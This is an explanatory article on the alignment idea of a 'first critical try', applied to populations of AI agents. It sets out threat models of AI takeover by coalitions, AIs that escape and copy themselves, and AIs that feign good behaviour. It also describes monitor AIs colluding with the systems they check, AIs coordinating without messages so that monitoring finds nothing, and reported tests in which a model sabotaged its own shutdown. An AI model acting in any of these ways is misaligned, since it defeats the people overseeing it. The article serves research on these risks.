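# Critical points for populations of AI systems

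## The first critical try, and why it is usually told about one AI

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a first critical try is the first occasion on which a failure of alignment would be catastrophic and impossible to correct afterwards. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Engineers normally study why a prototype failed and use what they learn to improve the next one. Those who warn of a first critical try think that the developers of very capable AI will at some point lose this option, because a failure would kill them or at least leave them unable to intervene.

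Most people who make the argument describe a single AI that becomes able to overpower humanity, and ask whether it will. But several companies run AI models at the same time, each model in many copies. Many of these copies work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision and sometimes interacting with one another. The danger may then come from many systems combined, none of which could overpower humanity alone. Whether there is still a first critical try in that case depends on exactly what the original claim includes.

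### Terms

- Instance: one running copy of a model. A company that puts a thousand copies of the same model to work has a thousand instances.
- Population: all the AI instances under discussion, whether they are copies of one model or systems of several developers.
- Multipolar: describes a world in which several AI systems or their owners hold power and none of them dominates.
- Critical point: the moment or condition at which a first critical try begins, however one defines it.
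- Decisive strategic advantage: the ability to disempower all humans if one tries. One AI may have it, or a set of AIs.

Writers on AI apply the term "decisive strategic advantage" to different kinds of holders. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how foreign governments might react to one country's lead in AI, applies it to states: a country has the advantage if it can secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Others apply it to an AI company with overwhelming hard power. Here the holder is always an AI or a set of AIs, and the term describes only an ability, so a perfectly well-behaved AI could have the advantage and never use it.

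### Yudkowsky's formulation

The best-known wording comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI whose abilities are as broad as a person's. In the third item, he argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at operating an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, because running an unaligned system at that level would kill everybody on Earth and there would be no second attempt. He attributes most of the problem's lethality to this lack of retries. With unlimited retries, he thinks people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

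His standard for success is low. He would accept an AI that carried out some enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doubts that developers can meet even that standard with the techniques they have.

Yudkowsky illustrates the dangerous level with several cases, and in each the danger comes from a single "something". One AI can build molecular machinery and has permission to do so. Another lacks permission but can get onto the internet and pay a person to mix the ingredients. A third breaks into enough computers to build a system smarter than itself, and a fourth manipulates people through whatever channel connects it to them.

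The formulation's first assumption is that one system is enough. Elsewhere in the MIRI list, Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable mind with a moderately good connection to the world could bootstrap its way to overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. In his example, which has no other AI to notice or stop the plan, the AI emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, persuades someone to combine the proteins that come back, and goes on to build its own factory.

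He also assumes that failures are survivable below some dangerous level of ability and fatal above it. He grants that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but he assumes that a fatal error would leave no one alive to study it and revise the methods.

Other developers also appear in the list. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to do the same. But he treats each of them as the builder of another system that could destroy the world by itself, and the list contains very little about what happens when many weaker systems run together.

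Reviewers paid particular attention to this focus on one AI when Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clara Collier, in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, objected that their policy proposals rest on the belief that the danger will come from a single superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, which other systems can neither monitor nor counter. She said they do little to defend this very specific belief. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of several critics quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, an online post about the book's reception, likewise thought Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one AI that "wakes up" too fast for anyone to notice.

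Yudkowsky rejects this reading. He has complained that people mistake his point for a claim about sudden leaps or about one dominant system. He restated his point in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). A passage that readers quote in the comments describes a point when there is enough superintelligence around that it could kill humanity "if they tried". The word "they" suggests more than one AI, but it is unclear whether the reasoning carries over to several AIs, since the worked examples that support it all involve one.

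### Three claims in one

The formulation contains three separate claims, and a person can hold one without the others.

1. The moment claim: there is a first moment at which a failure of alignment is fatal.
2. The choice claim: what happens then depends on what the AI chooses to do, and no longer on what it is able to do.
3. The rehearsal claim: earlier, safer trials do not teach developers enough to get that moment right.

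If some AI will one day have a decisive strategic advantage, the moment claim follows almost immediately, because there must be a first time that an AI has one. That first time is the critical try. It may happen without anyone noticing, and surviving it once is not enough, because the next, more capable model presents the same test again.

One commenter on *Irretrievability* proposed that a try is critical when trying is itself likely to prevent further attempts. This is different from having a deadline. In the commenter's example, engineers need to protect Earth from an asteroid. If they can send a rocket to deflect it, watch the result and send another, they have a deadline but can try as many times as it allows. If they instead build a shield close to Earth, they learn whether it works only when the asteroid arrives, so they get one try however fast they build. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers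 also face a time limit, because rivals will catch up, but he lists it as an additional difficulty.

The choice claim explains why alignment matters so much once an AI could take over. Until then, people are protected both because an AI may not want to take over and because it would fail if it tried. After that, only the first protection remains. Similarly, a dishonest clerk can't rob a bank's vault without a key, but once the bank hands one over, the money is safe only if the clerk is honest.

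Most of the argument over AI risk concerns the rehearsal claim. Yudkowsky's case for it begins from the way developers train AI. They let a model act, score the result and adjust the model accordingly. They cannot do this with actions that kill the people doing the scoring, so they must train at a level of ability where mistakes are harmless and rely on the good behaviour carrying over to a level where mistakes are not. He gives several reasons why it might not:

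- A more capable AI has options, in the world and in its own thinking, that a weaker one lacked. Problems that developers suppressed in the weaker AI may come back.
- Some problems may not show up at all until late. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that deliberately behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If that problem is about average in how early it appears, he reckons, then roughly half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after it.
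- The option of overthrowing the developers may be one that an AI first meets when it is real.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the last of these with an analogy. Someone who wonders whether a colleague would make a safe dictator could first let him play dictator of a small town. The trial would reveal little, because he knows the townspeople can still throw him out.

### Needing to succeed first time, and being unable to learn beforehand

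Within weeks of the 2022 list, Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI models on human feedback, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. His first complaint was that Yudkowsky often slides between two claims: that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Christiano accepts the first, which is the moment claim described above, and rejects the second, which is a strong version of the rehearsal claim.

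He gives several reasons for denying this. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures to experiment on. They also have standards for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, that they cannot yet meet but can work towards. They can investigate deceptive good behaviour in advance. And he sees no single great leap from weak to strong systems in AI development, because developers keep training systems as ability gradually rises.

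Christiano thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late. He concludes that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has much less effect on the scientific problem.

Four years later, commenters on *Irretrievability* were still arguing about whether he had been fair. One side pointed out that Yudkowsky had asked whether people can learn enough, and had never denied that they can learn something. A commenter compared the exchange to a painter asking whether the month's sales will cover the rent and being told that selling paintings brings in money. Others replied that Yudkowsky does often talk as if there were very little to learn, and that his new post gave no figures to settle how much carries over.

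The 2022 text supports the first side on the narrow point, since it says outright that weaker systems yield all sorts of information. The rehearsal claim is therefore about whether they yield enough, which is a question of degree and evidence. Christiano's distinction still holds for this version of the claim, because even a strong case that some moment will be fatal does not measure how well developers can prepare.

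### When a first try is frightening

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, three of which belong to sets of AIs, points out that first critical tries are ordinary. A person who buys a bottle of water and takes a sip is making one. If the water contains a deadly poison, the drinker will die and can't learn from the mistake. Nobody worries, because the water is almost certainly fine. Any failure that a person wants never to happen has to be avoided the first time and every time after that. So "we only get one try" is cause for alarm only if there is also reason to think the try is likely to go wrong.

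Even a difficult first try can go well. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which people got right the first time by practising where less was at stake, in conditions realistic enough to teach them what they needed. Two months before the landing, Apollo 10 astronauts flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and came back.

Yudkowsky prefers examples of space flight going wrong. *Irretrievability* opens with Viking 1, one of two Mars probes that together cost NASA about a billion dollars in 1970 money. It worked on the surface for six years before its battery began to degrade seriously. Engineers could only fix problems remotely from Earth, so when they lost their only channel for doing that, they lost the probe.

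The cases differ in how likely failure was and how well people could prepare for it, and the same two questions matter for AI. Someone can accept that AI will reach a point where failure would be fatal and still be fairly calm about it if they think that trained models usually turn out well-meaning, or that tests on weaker models carry over reliably to stronger ones. They have good reason to worry if they think that models are often misaligned and hide it from their testers.

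### A world in which no single system could win

Christiano also doubted the picture of the lone AI. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* argues that by the time any system can overpower humanity with molecular machinery, other AI systems will already exist, and they will either have killed people by more ordinary means or have greatly advanced human research. He did think there was a good chance of an abrupt coup, but he wrote of "AI systems", in the plural, carrying it out.

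Suppose four developers each run 50,000 agents, which write software, guard computer networks, manage warehouses, or check the work of other agents. If one agent tries to seize power, the other 199,999 and the people who employ them could stop it. Suppose too that no developer's whole fleet could defeat the rest. This world is multipolar, and no single system in it has a decisive strategic advantage.

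It is hard to say when the moment claim would come true here, because no developer switches on a machine that could win on its own. One developer might add 5,000 agents in March, and another might put its agents in charge of part of an electricity grid in June. Any danger would come from all the agents together, which nobody launched as a whole and perhaps nobody has counted.

The choice claim also changes when there are many AIs. One rogue agent can't get past all the safeguards alone. But many of those safeguards are other agents, so people's safety still depends on the choices of a great many AIs. Those choices may not be independent. In July 2026, agents worked together even though their operators had meant to isolate them.

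Developers get more practice than Yudkowsky's lone AI would allow, because each can watch one agent or a thousand fail and still be alive to study the result. But none of them can safely test all four fleets at once in the real world, when the fleets could actually take over. Which of the three claims still hold if no single system could win?

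## Four definitions of a critical point for a set of AI systems

In a multipolar world, the moment claim is hard to judge until someone defines which moment counts. Joe Carlsmith proposed four definitions in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (June 2024). He starts from the first time a single AI has a decisive strategic advantage and works out what it would mean for a set of AIs to have one.

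| Kind of advantage | Condition | What must happen for disaster | How hard it is to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over if it tried, with no help from other AI agents. | That agent tries. | Avoidable, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | A set of AI agents would succeed if they coordinated to take over, and they could coordinate if they tried. | All of them try, and they work together. | Harder than unilateral |
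| Short-term correlation | If every agent in some set sought power in harmful ways within a fairly short period, nearly all humans would lose power, even if the agents did not coordinate. | All of them choose to seek power within that period. | Harder than coordination |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a fairly long period. | All of them choose to seek power at some time in that period. | Easier than short-term correlation |

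In the last column, "avoid" means that AIs never get into that position. Carlsmith mostly discusses this, and treats whether AIs in that position would do any harm as a separate question.

### Why some are harder to avoid than others

Yudkowsky's examples are all unilateral. Carlsmith doesn't assume that any AI will ever have a unilateral advantage, and thinks people should work to make sure that none does. That means keeping the rest of the world powerful relative to each AI, by spreading power widely (including the power that comes from AI) and constantly improving defences. This gets much harder if one AI starts far ahead of the others or can gain power very quickly, for instance by copying or improving itself.

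A set of AIs has a coordination advantage if they are strong enough together to overpower humanity and are also able to coordinate. Four AIs that could easily overpower humanity as a team don't have this advantage if people read every message between them and would stop any plot. Carlsmith suggests avoiding or delaying it by depending less on AI agents to hold back other AI agents, and by stopping agents from coordinating. He still expects some set of AIs to gain this advantage eventually if development continues unabated, mainly because the defenders against a powerful AI will probably be other powerful AIs.

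With a correlation advantage, the agents don't need to know about one another. In Carlsmith's example, one agent escapes from its developer and copies itself across servers in one country, and another later does the same in a different country without having heard of the first. If this happens often enough and people can't contain it, humans end up with no power, even if the agents are fighting each other throughout.

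Carlsmith splits this case by time because otherwise it would be too easy to satisfy. If every AI agent turned on people at the same instant, people might well lose, but without coordination that would be too extraordinary a coincidence to worry about. Longer periods are more worrying because the agents' actions don't have to coincide as closely. A war, for example, might give many agents a reason to grab power in the same month.

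He ranks the short-term version as the hardest to avoid. People can prevent a coordination advantage by isolating the agents from one another, but this doesn't stop agents that act separately. The long-term version would be worse, since failures years apart could add up to a disaster, but it is easier to prevent. If two escapes happen six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins.

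An advantage that belongs to a set of AIs is harder to avoid than one that belongs to a single AI, but more has to go wrong before it ends in disaster. Every member of some sufficient set has to turn bad, whereas one bad agent is enough in the unilateral case.

### How the four fit together

Carlsmith notes that a unilateral advantage is a special case of a coordination advantage. In this case, the set has only one member.

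A long-term correlation advantage normally brings a short-term one with it. A world that can't survive a series of failures spread over several years presumably can't survive the same failures within a week, when people have less time to respond to each. There could be exceptions if people failed to react to a slow series of failures but were frightened into shutting everything down when the same failures came in quick succession.

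Coordination and correlation don't imply each other. Suppose one AI handles a company's payments and another checks them for fraud. If they cooperate, the checker can approve thefts it recognises, and both profit. If each pursues only its own interests, the checker may report the thief to protect its position. The pair could therefore be fairly harmless unless they cooperate. Agents that have no contact can still be dangerous together if each is so hard to recapture that people can't cope with several escapes at once.

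So there can be several first critical tries, at different dates. If AIs gain power gradually, a set of AIs will probably become dangerous before any single AI does. There might be years in which several AIs could take over together but none could alone.

### An illustration with four AIs

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 100 units of power and anyone with at least 50 can take over. Humans hold 30 units, and four AIs hold the rest: Ash has 25, Beech 20, Cedar 15 and Elm 10.

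No AI has a unilateral advantage, since even Ash is 25 units short. The six possible pairs also fail, because the strongest of them, Ash and Beech, has only 45. Larger groups do better:

| Group | Units | Enough to take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Ash, Beech, Cedar | 60 | Yes |
| Ash, Beech, Elm | 55 | Yes |
| Ash, Cedar, Elm | 50 | Yes, just |
| Beech, Cedar, Elm | 45 | No |
| All four | 70 | Yes |

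Every successful group contains Ash, so if people could be sure of only one AI, they should choose Ash. The other three can't succeed without it, even though together they hold more power. None of them matters as much, since Ash can always replace one with another.

These groups have a coordination advantage only if they can coordinate. If Ash cannot reach the others, the groups have no such advantage, regardless of their total units.

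It also matters how likely the AIs are to turn against people together, even if their units of power stay the same. Suppose each of the four has a 10% chance of turning against people. If those chances are independent, the chance that Ash and at least two others all do so is about 0.3%. If the AIs share a flaw that makes either all four do so or none, the chance is 10%.

Now suppose that humans can regain control of the AIs one at a time, in the order in which the AIs defect, and that each takes a month. Suppose too that humans lose for good as soon as the AIs outside human control hold a total of 50 units, even if those AIs aren't cooperating.

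If Ash defects on Monday, Beech on Wednesday and Cedar on Friday, humans have no time to regain any of them. By Friday, 60 units are out of human control, and humans have lost. If instead Ash defects in January, Beech in July and Cedar the following January, humans regain each one before the next defects and never face more than 25 units at once. These AIs have a short-term correlation advantage but not a long-term one.

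The boundary between the two isn't quite where one might expect. If only three AIs defect, all of them must do so within a month, before humans regain the first. But a fourth defection can stretch the period by keeping humans busy:

1. Beech defects on day 0, and humans start work on it.
2. Ash defects on day 25. Humans regain Beech on day 30 and turn to Ash.
3. Cedar defects on day 40.
4. Elm defects on day 55, while humans are still working on Ash. Ash, Cedar and Elm now hold exactly 50 units, and humans have lost.

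Nearly eight weeks passed between the first defection and the last.

If humans needed 18 months to regain control of each AI, even defections six months apart would be fatal, because Ash, Beech and Cedar would all be out of control by the end of the first year. The same four AIs would then have a long-term correlation advantage, though no stronger than before. Carlsmith gives no figures for a "relatively short" or "relatively long" period, but the example suggests measuring both against how quickly people can regain control. It also suggests that people can create or remove a critical point without changing the AIs, by recovering control more slowly or quickly.

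The real power of a set of AIs isn't always the sum of their units. Two AIs that are fighting each other may be less dangerous than that sum, and two with complementary skills may be more dangerous.

### What counts as one agent

The example assumed that Ash was one agent, but a company might run a million instances of the model. If these count as a million agents, they need a coordination advantage to take over, whereas the same takeover is unilateral if they count as one.

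Carlsmith gives his own way of counting in a footnote and warns that he hasn't worked it out in detail. He treats a set of instances as one agent if they pass two tests:

- They work towards the same consequences in the world, described impartially, so that it makes no difference which instance brings them about or benefits.
- They have a common origin.

Copies of the same weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves) pass both tests if their goals are impartial. So do updated versions that keep the same goals, and new AIs that older ones train to share them. AIs from different companies don't pass, even if they happen to want the same things. Copies that each care about what happens to their own instance don't pass either.

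He compares this to human clones. A selfish person's clones count as separate agents because each looks after itself. An altruist's clones count as one agent because they all work for the same cause. But the altruist and an equally altruistic friend still count as two agents, since they have no common origin.

Whether a collective definition is needed depends on how agents are counted. Suppose Ash, Cedar and Elm turn out to be three fleets running the same model, and all the copies want the same impartial outcome. On Carlsmith's count, they are one agent with 50 units, which has a unilateral advantage. If each copy instead wants to preserve itself, there is no such agent, and the danger comes from coordination or correlation among the copies. The count makes no difference in the earlier case of four developers with 50,000 agents each, because no fleet there could defeat the rest even if it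 counted as a single agent.

Legal scholars have reached a similar view of counting for a different purpose. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want the law to punish and reward AI agents directly, so they need to know which systems a penalty would affect. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, and the law must treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to Betty's crimes while Betty carries on, and the law must treat them as one. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law must count agents by the structure of their goals.

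But they don't require a common origin. On their account, AIs from several companies could in principle form one agent if they pursued the same goals closely enough. Carlsmith would call these several agents coordinating, so someone who counts agents by goals alone will find more unilateral advantages than Carlsmith does in the same situation.

It is hard to find out what goals real copies have. Arbel and colleagues point to tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The testers also tried telling models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Models that already resisted shutdown then resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models care about their copies as they would about themselves, since a model that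 cared only about its own instance would have no reason to mind whether others existed. This evidence is fairly weak, because the added words also tell the model that the shutdown is permanent, and a model might react to that without caring about its copies.

Shared weights don't guarantee shared goals. *The Pando Problem*, an online essay about AI individuality, points out that the same weights could support a helpful character called Claude and a sneaky one called Fraud. A fleet in which half the instances play Claude and half play Fraud would have one set of weights but two sets of goals, and it would fail Carlsmith's first test.

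Researchers have also looked at how models themselves draw the line. *models differ in identity propensities*, an online post about these experiments, lists six possible boundaries for an AI's self:

- the single instance
- the weights
- the collective of all instances running at the same time
- the lineage of a model family across its versions
- the character
- the whole system of model, memory, tools and social context

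*This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes experiments on whether models can adopt these boundaries and whether doing so affects what they do. *The Artificial Self*, the paper behind the experiments, argues that a model's picture of itself causes behaviour. If that is right, the number of agents isn't fixed when training ends. Developers could turn one agent into a million, or a million into one, by changing how the instances think of themselves, and might do so by accident.

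Philosophers who ask where an AI's mind is have considered other units, each with practical difficulties. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews a list drawn up by the philosopher David Chalmers in 2025. Chalmers rejects the model itself as the individual, partly because it is an abstract object that doesn't change over time, whereas an instance changes during a conversation. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because one chip can process many conversations at once and one conversation can be spread over many chips. Another option is the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever the hardware. But some services switch between models during a conversation, which would then contain more than one mind. If each conversation contains at least one individual, a company with a million open conversations has at least a million individuals, and nearly any takeover by AI would be collective.

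Judging the danger doesn't require deciding where the mind is, because a takeover by a million conversations with one goal would be equally bad whether they were one mind or a million.

Carlsmith's own count has a more serious weakness, because copies that want exactly the same thing may still be unable to communicate. Suppose a takeover needs 10,000 copies to act within the same hour, and the company keeps them all apart. If the copies count as one agent, whether that agent "could take over if it tried" depends on whether the copies can coordinate. The coordination condition was meant to raise that question, but counting the copies as one agent hides it.

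Carlsmith later considered a simpler rule, under which each copy of the weights is a separate AI. He expected this to give some odd results too. One chat with a model may draw on several copies, though it feels like talking to one agent. And if a single copy escapes, multiplies and takes over with the help of its copies, he would still be inclined to call that unilateral, because it started with one AI. Whichever rule one uses, he thought it worth tracking how easily the AIs can coordinate, how much they want to, and how much misalignment in one raises the chance of misalignment in the others. These three facts are a better guide to how dangerous a fleet is than the number of AIs one counts in it.

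### Chances of success rise gradually

All four definitions treat takeover as something that AIs either can or can't do. Carlsmith concedes that this is a simplification. Any attempt has some probability of success, so there may be no point at which an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, just a succession of AIs, each more likely than the last to succeed if it tried.

A commenter on *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* asked whether the critical try begins at a 50%, 90% or 99% chance of success. The choice can change which model counts as the first critical try. Suppose a developer builds five models in turn, and their chances of taking over if they tried are 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 95%. The first critical try is the fourth model if the threshold is 50%, but the fifth if it is 90%.

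But if all the models tried, people would have only a 75% chance of surviving the first three attempts and a 30% chance of surviving four. Someone who set the threshold at 90% would expect the first critical try to come with the fifth model, by which time there would already be a 70% chance that people had not survived an earlier attempt. These figures are surely too pessimistic, because they assume that people change nothing after a failed revolt, but a model well below any sensible threshold can still pose a terrible risk.

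The same commenter objected that nobody can recognise a critical try in advance. People can only tell that a try was not critical, and only after an AI rebels and they defeat it. The AI can't be sure either. It might attack too early because it overestimates its chances, or hold back when it would have won. If it held back, people would get through their first critical try with a malevolent AI still in place, and it might kill them a few tries later. The commenter would drop the phrase "first critical try" and talk only about decisive strategic advantage. That would still leave the problem of where to draw the line, because the advantage itself comes in degrees.

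For a set of AIs the line is even more blurred, because some members may not carry out the plan. Ash, Beech and Cedar have more than enough power between them. Suppose their plan has a 90% chance of working if all three carry it out, but each has only an 80% chance of doing so. Their overall chance of success is then about 46%. A set that looks sure to win based on its total units may therefore have a less than even chance once the risk of members dropping out is included.

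The moment claim is still useful, but it is less precise. People need lights at midnight even though there is no exact minute when it becomes dark. Similarly, failures will become steadily more likely to be fatal over a period of time, possibly a long one. Developers who want to draw a line within that period have to choose it based on how much risk they will accept. Someone who won't accept a 1% chance of disaster should worry about the first of the five models.

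The choice claim becomes gradual as well. An AI with a 20% chance of taking over has to consider that it will probably fail and that people may then shut it down or retrain it. It might behave well for that reason alone, even if it is badly misaligned. As an AI's odds improve, people's safety depends less on this caution and more on whether the AI wants to take over, because an AI that is almost certain to win has little reason to think about failure.

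### An advantage without a strategy

The term "decisive strategic advantage" suits a single AI with a plan, or a group of AIs with a shared plan. It fits the correlation cases badly. Carlsmith admits he is stretching the term, since agents that don't coordinate won't necessarily follow a coherent strategy.

An AI with a unilateral advantage can disempower humanity if it tries. In a correlation case, perhaps no agent is trying to do that. One agent may want more computers, another may want control of a company's money, and a third may just want to avoid being switched off. Each gets what it wants, and together they cause humans to lose control. No agent faced a choice between taking over the world and leaving it alone, so it would not help to ask any of them whether it would take over if it could. Developers would have to ask whether each agent would seize smaller amounts of power, and how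 much of that the world could withstand.

It seems clearer to describe these cases as a weakness in the world than as an ability of the AIs. Similarly, we would say that a city of wooden houses is vulnerable to several fires in one night, rather than that the fires have an advantage. Carlsmith later wrote about conditions of "vulnerability", in which people keep their power only because they actively restrict what AIs can do or because the AIs choose not to abuse what they could do.

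The border between coordination and correlation can also be unclear. Suppose one AI openly rebels and others, without having exchanged messages or agreed on a plan, join in because they expect to share the winnings. Carlsmith says this blurs the line but looks more like the uncoordinated kind, since it needs no communication beforehand. But if coordination includes acting together on shared expectations, the AIs that join are coordinating from the moment they decide to back the rebel. The difference matters for attempts to prevent coordination by monitoring messages, because there may be none to find.

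Another commenter, on *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, doubted that such definitions tell people anything, since if AI kills everyone, there will obviously have been some moment when that became inevitable. The commenter imagined telling someone in the 1950s that by 2024 people would carry an AI agent in their phones and rely on it for directions to the shops. That person might well think the agent could take control of the world, yet nobody worries that Apple's Siri will coordinate to send everyone the wrong way. The commenter thought people should study what existing models can do and stop trying to reason out what future ones will be like.

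The commenter is right that the definitions predict nothing, since each describes only what would follow if certain AIs acted in a certain way. But they can help people decide what to measure. Someone who worries about coordination needs to test whether agents can communicate without supervision. That test is of little use against uncoordinated failures, where it matters more how quickly people can regain control of a system. Other commenters thought the definitions leave out an important possibility, that people might lose control without any AI or set of AIs first gaining the ability to take over.

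The condition can also mean very little if the set is too large. Carlsmith observes that no human today could take over the world alone, but that various sets of humans already have something like a coordination or correlation advantage, at least within individual countries. If all the soldiers in a country turned on everyone else, the civilians could do very little to stop them. People don't usually worry about this, partly because they believe most soldiers are decent, which is the human equivalent of alignment. They are also reassured by how hard it would be for so many people to agree on a plot, keep it secret and trust each other to carry it out. Those difficulties might be much smaller for a million copies of the same model.

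## The view that many AI systems would act as one

Some writers think advanced AIs would easily overcome those difficulties. In their view, a multipolar world still has a first critical try, which comes when some coalition of AIs first becomes able to win.

To establish that a critical point will come, proponents of this view need to show that a coalition of AI systems would be strong enough and that its members could coordinate. To show that people should fear it, they also need to explain why the members would want to coordinate. Different arguments support each of these points, so an objection to one may not affect the others.

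### Relying on AIs to restrain AIs

Carlsmith's argument in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* is about strength. It starts from the defences that people would need against one very capable AI, Agent A:

1. At some point, developers build an Agent A so powerful that only other powerful AI agents can stop it from taking over.
2. People therefore use Agents B, C and D to restrain it.
3. Without B, C and D, the remaining defences are too weak to stop A.
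4. So if all four agents were on the same side, they could take over.

He expects this kind of dependence in several areas. Protecting a network from a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent defender. If people can't follow what an AI assistant is doing, they may need another AI to supervise it. And a country whose enemy has an AI-run army may want one of its own.

B, C and D don't have to attack anyone, because A wins if they stop doing their jobs. So people who use several AIs to keep any one of them from gaining an advantage may let the AIs gain one by coordinating. There would still be a first critical try, but it would involve a group of AIs instead of a single one.

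Carlsmith gives several reasons to doubt the first step. Some of the defence may come from AI tools that aren't agents, such as a program that finds flaws in software but has no aims of its own. People may also be able to use technology they can check themselves. If a dam's gates open only when someone turns a wheel by hand, AIs can't open them just by agreeing with each other to do so. And in some areas, defence may be so much easier than attack that people need little help. Carlsmith still thinks the first step will probably hold if development continues unabated.

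Even if all four steps hold, they show only that the agents together have enough power. If B cannot communicate privately with A, the two may be unable to coordinate.

### How many copies could run

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them. He imagined an AI that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training such an AI costs far more than running it, so a developer that can afford the training can also afford a great many copies. His estimate works as follows:

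- Training takes 10³⁰ operations (single calculations on a computer chip).
- Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second.
- The computing that went into training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years.
- It could equally run about 300 million copies for one year.

Karnofsky took these figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing advanced AI will need, partly by comparison with the human brain. He chose values that fit an early arrival, around 2036, and thought a later date would mean more copies. Three hundred million copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers, so they might soon number in the billions.

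Parts of this forecast can now be compared with more recent estimates. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, is the one for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. By Karnofsky's figure for the computing each copy needs, that would run only about 160,000 copies for a year. But Epoch AI finds that training runs for leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If they continue to grow at that rate from Grok 4, released in 2025, they will reach 10³⁰ operations around 2030, well before Karnofsky's date.

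Nobody seems to have published a count of how many agents run at once, but some estimates exist of how much work the world's chips could do. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* puts the total for the last quarter of 2025 at between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) per second, depending on how much text the model has to take in with each request. The estimate is for a model similar to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model. If each agent writes 50 tokens per second without a break, that would be enough for 10 million to 400 million agents. The lower end is probably more realistic, because agents on long tasks take in a lot of text.

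Epoch AI adds that this capacity more than triples every year, which would bring the lower figure to over 30 million by late 2026. Capacity for agents is growing even faster. It grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

These figures are upper limits because they assume that every AI chip in the world runs agents and does nothing else. Rival companies also own the chips, and an AI of the kind Karnofsky imagined might need more computing per copy than Kimi K2.6. Even so, the number of copies that the whole world's chips could run may already be within about a factor of ten of the population he expected a single developer could run.

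One reader of Karnofsky's argument doubted that the gap between training and running costs would keep widening. The money spent training a language model would pay for it to generate roughly as much text as its training data contained. On this view, the number of copies a developer can afford to run will level off when the developer runs out of new data.

A more basic limitation is that Karnofsky assumes the AIs will work together against people, and leaves for later why they would. To the objection that AIs belonging to different companies and governments might hold each other back, he replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. That is true only if the AIs act together, so it can't be used as evidence that they will. Another reader pointed out that slave revolts have historically failed, and thought that billions of AIs would also find it hard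 to coordinate.

### Bargaining by reading code

Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently intelligent AIs could coordinate even if people deliberately set them against each other. Two items in the MIRI list contain the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Such AIs can reason about one another's code, or at least about what that code probably is.
2. Each can therefore work out whether another will keep a promise.
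3. This lets them make reliable deals without needing a court or a long history of trust.
4. Humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they can't take part in these deals.
5. The AIs end up behaving as a single agent, with humans outside it.

He expects 20 superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other and not with humanity.

In Yudkowsky's main example, one AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. People ask a second AI to check the designs, not knowing that it wants to fill the universe with paperclips. The designer commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. It doesn't need to know what the checker wants, as long as the checker can verify the commitment. For readers who find this too exotic, Yudkowsky offers a version in which the designer hides the code for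 a new superintelligence in its design, and the checker can see that this superintelligence will divide the universe between the two AIs.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, describes a similar deal. The AIs could build a joint successor whose goals are a weighted sum of their own, and hand all their resources to it. If one AI valued staples and another valued paperclips, a successor with equal weights would value both equally. No AI would have to rely on the others' goodwill after the takeover, as long as each could check the successor's goals before handing anything over.

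The essay also explains how AIs might cooperate without exchanging messages. It argues that AIs will reason more alike as they get better at reasoning, so each can predict the others from its own conclusions. Similarly, two suspects who know each other well might give the police the same alibi without having agreed on it. Humans would be in the position of a third suspect, whom the other two hardly know, and who looks like a liar because his story is different, although nobody meant to harm him.

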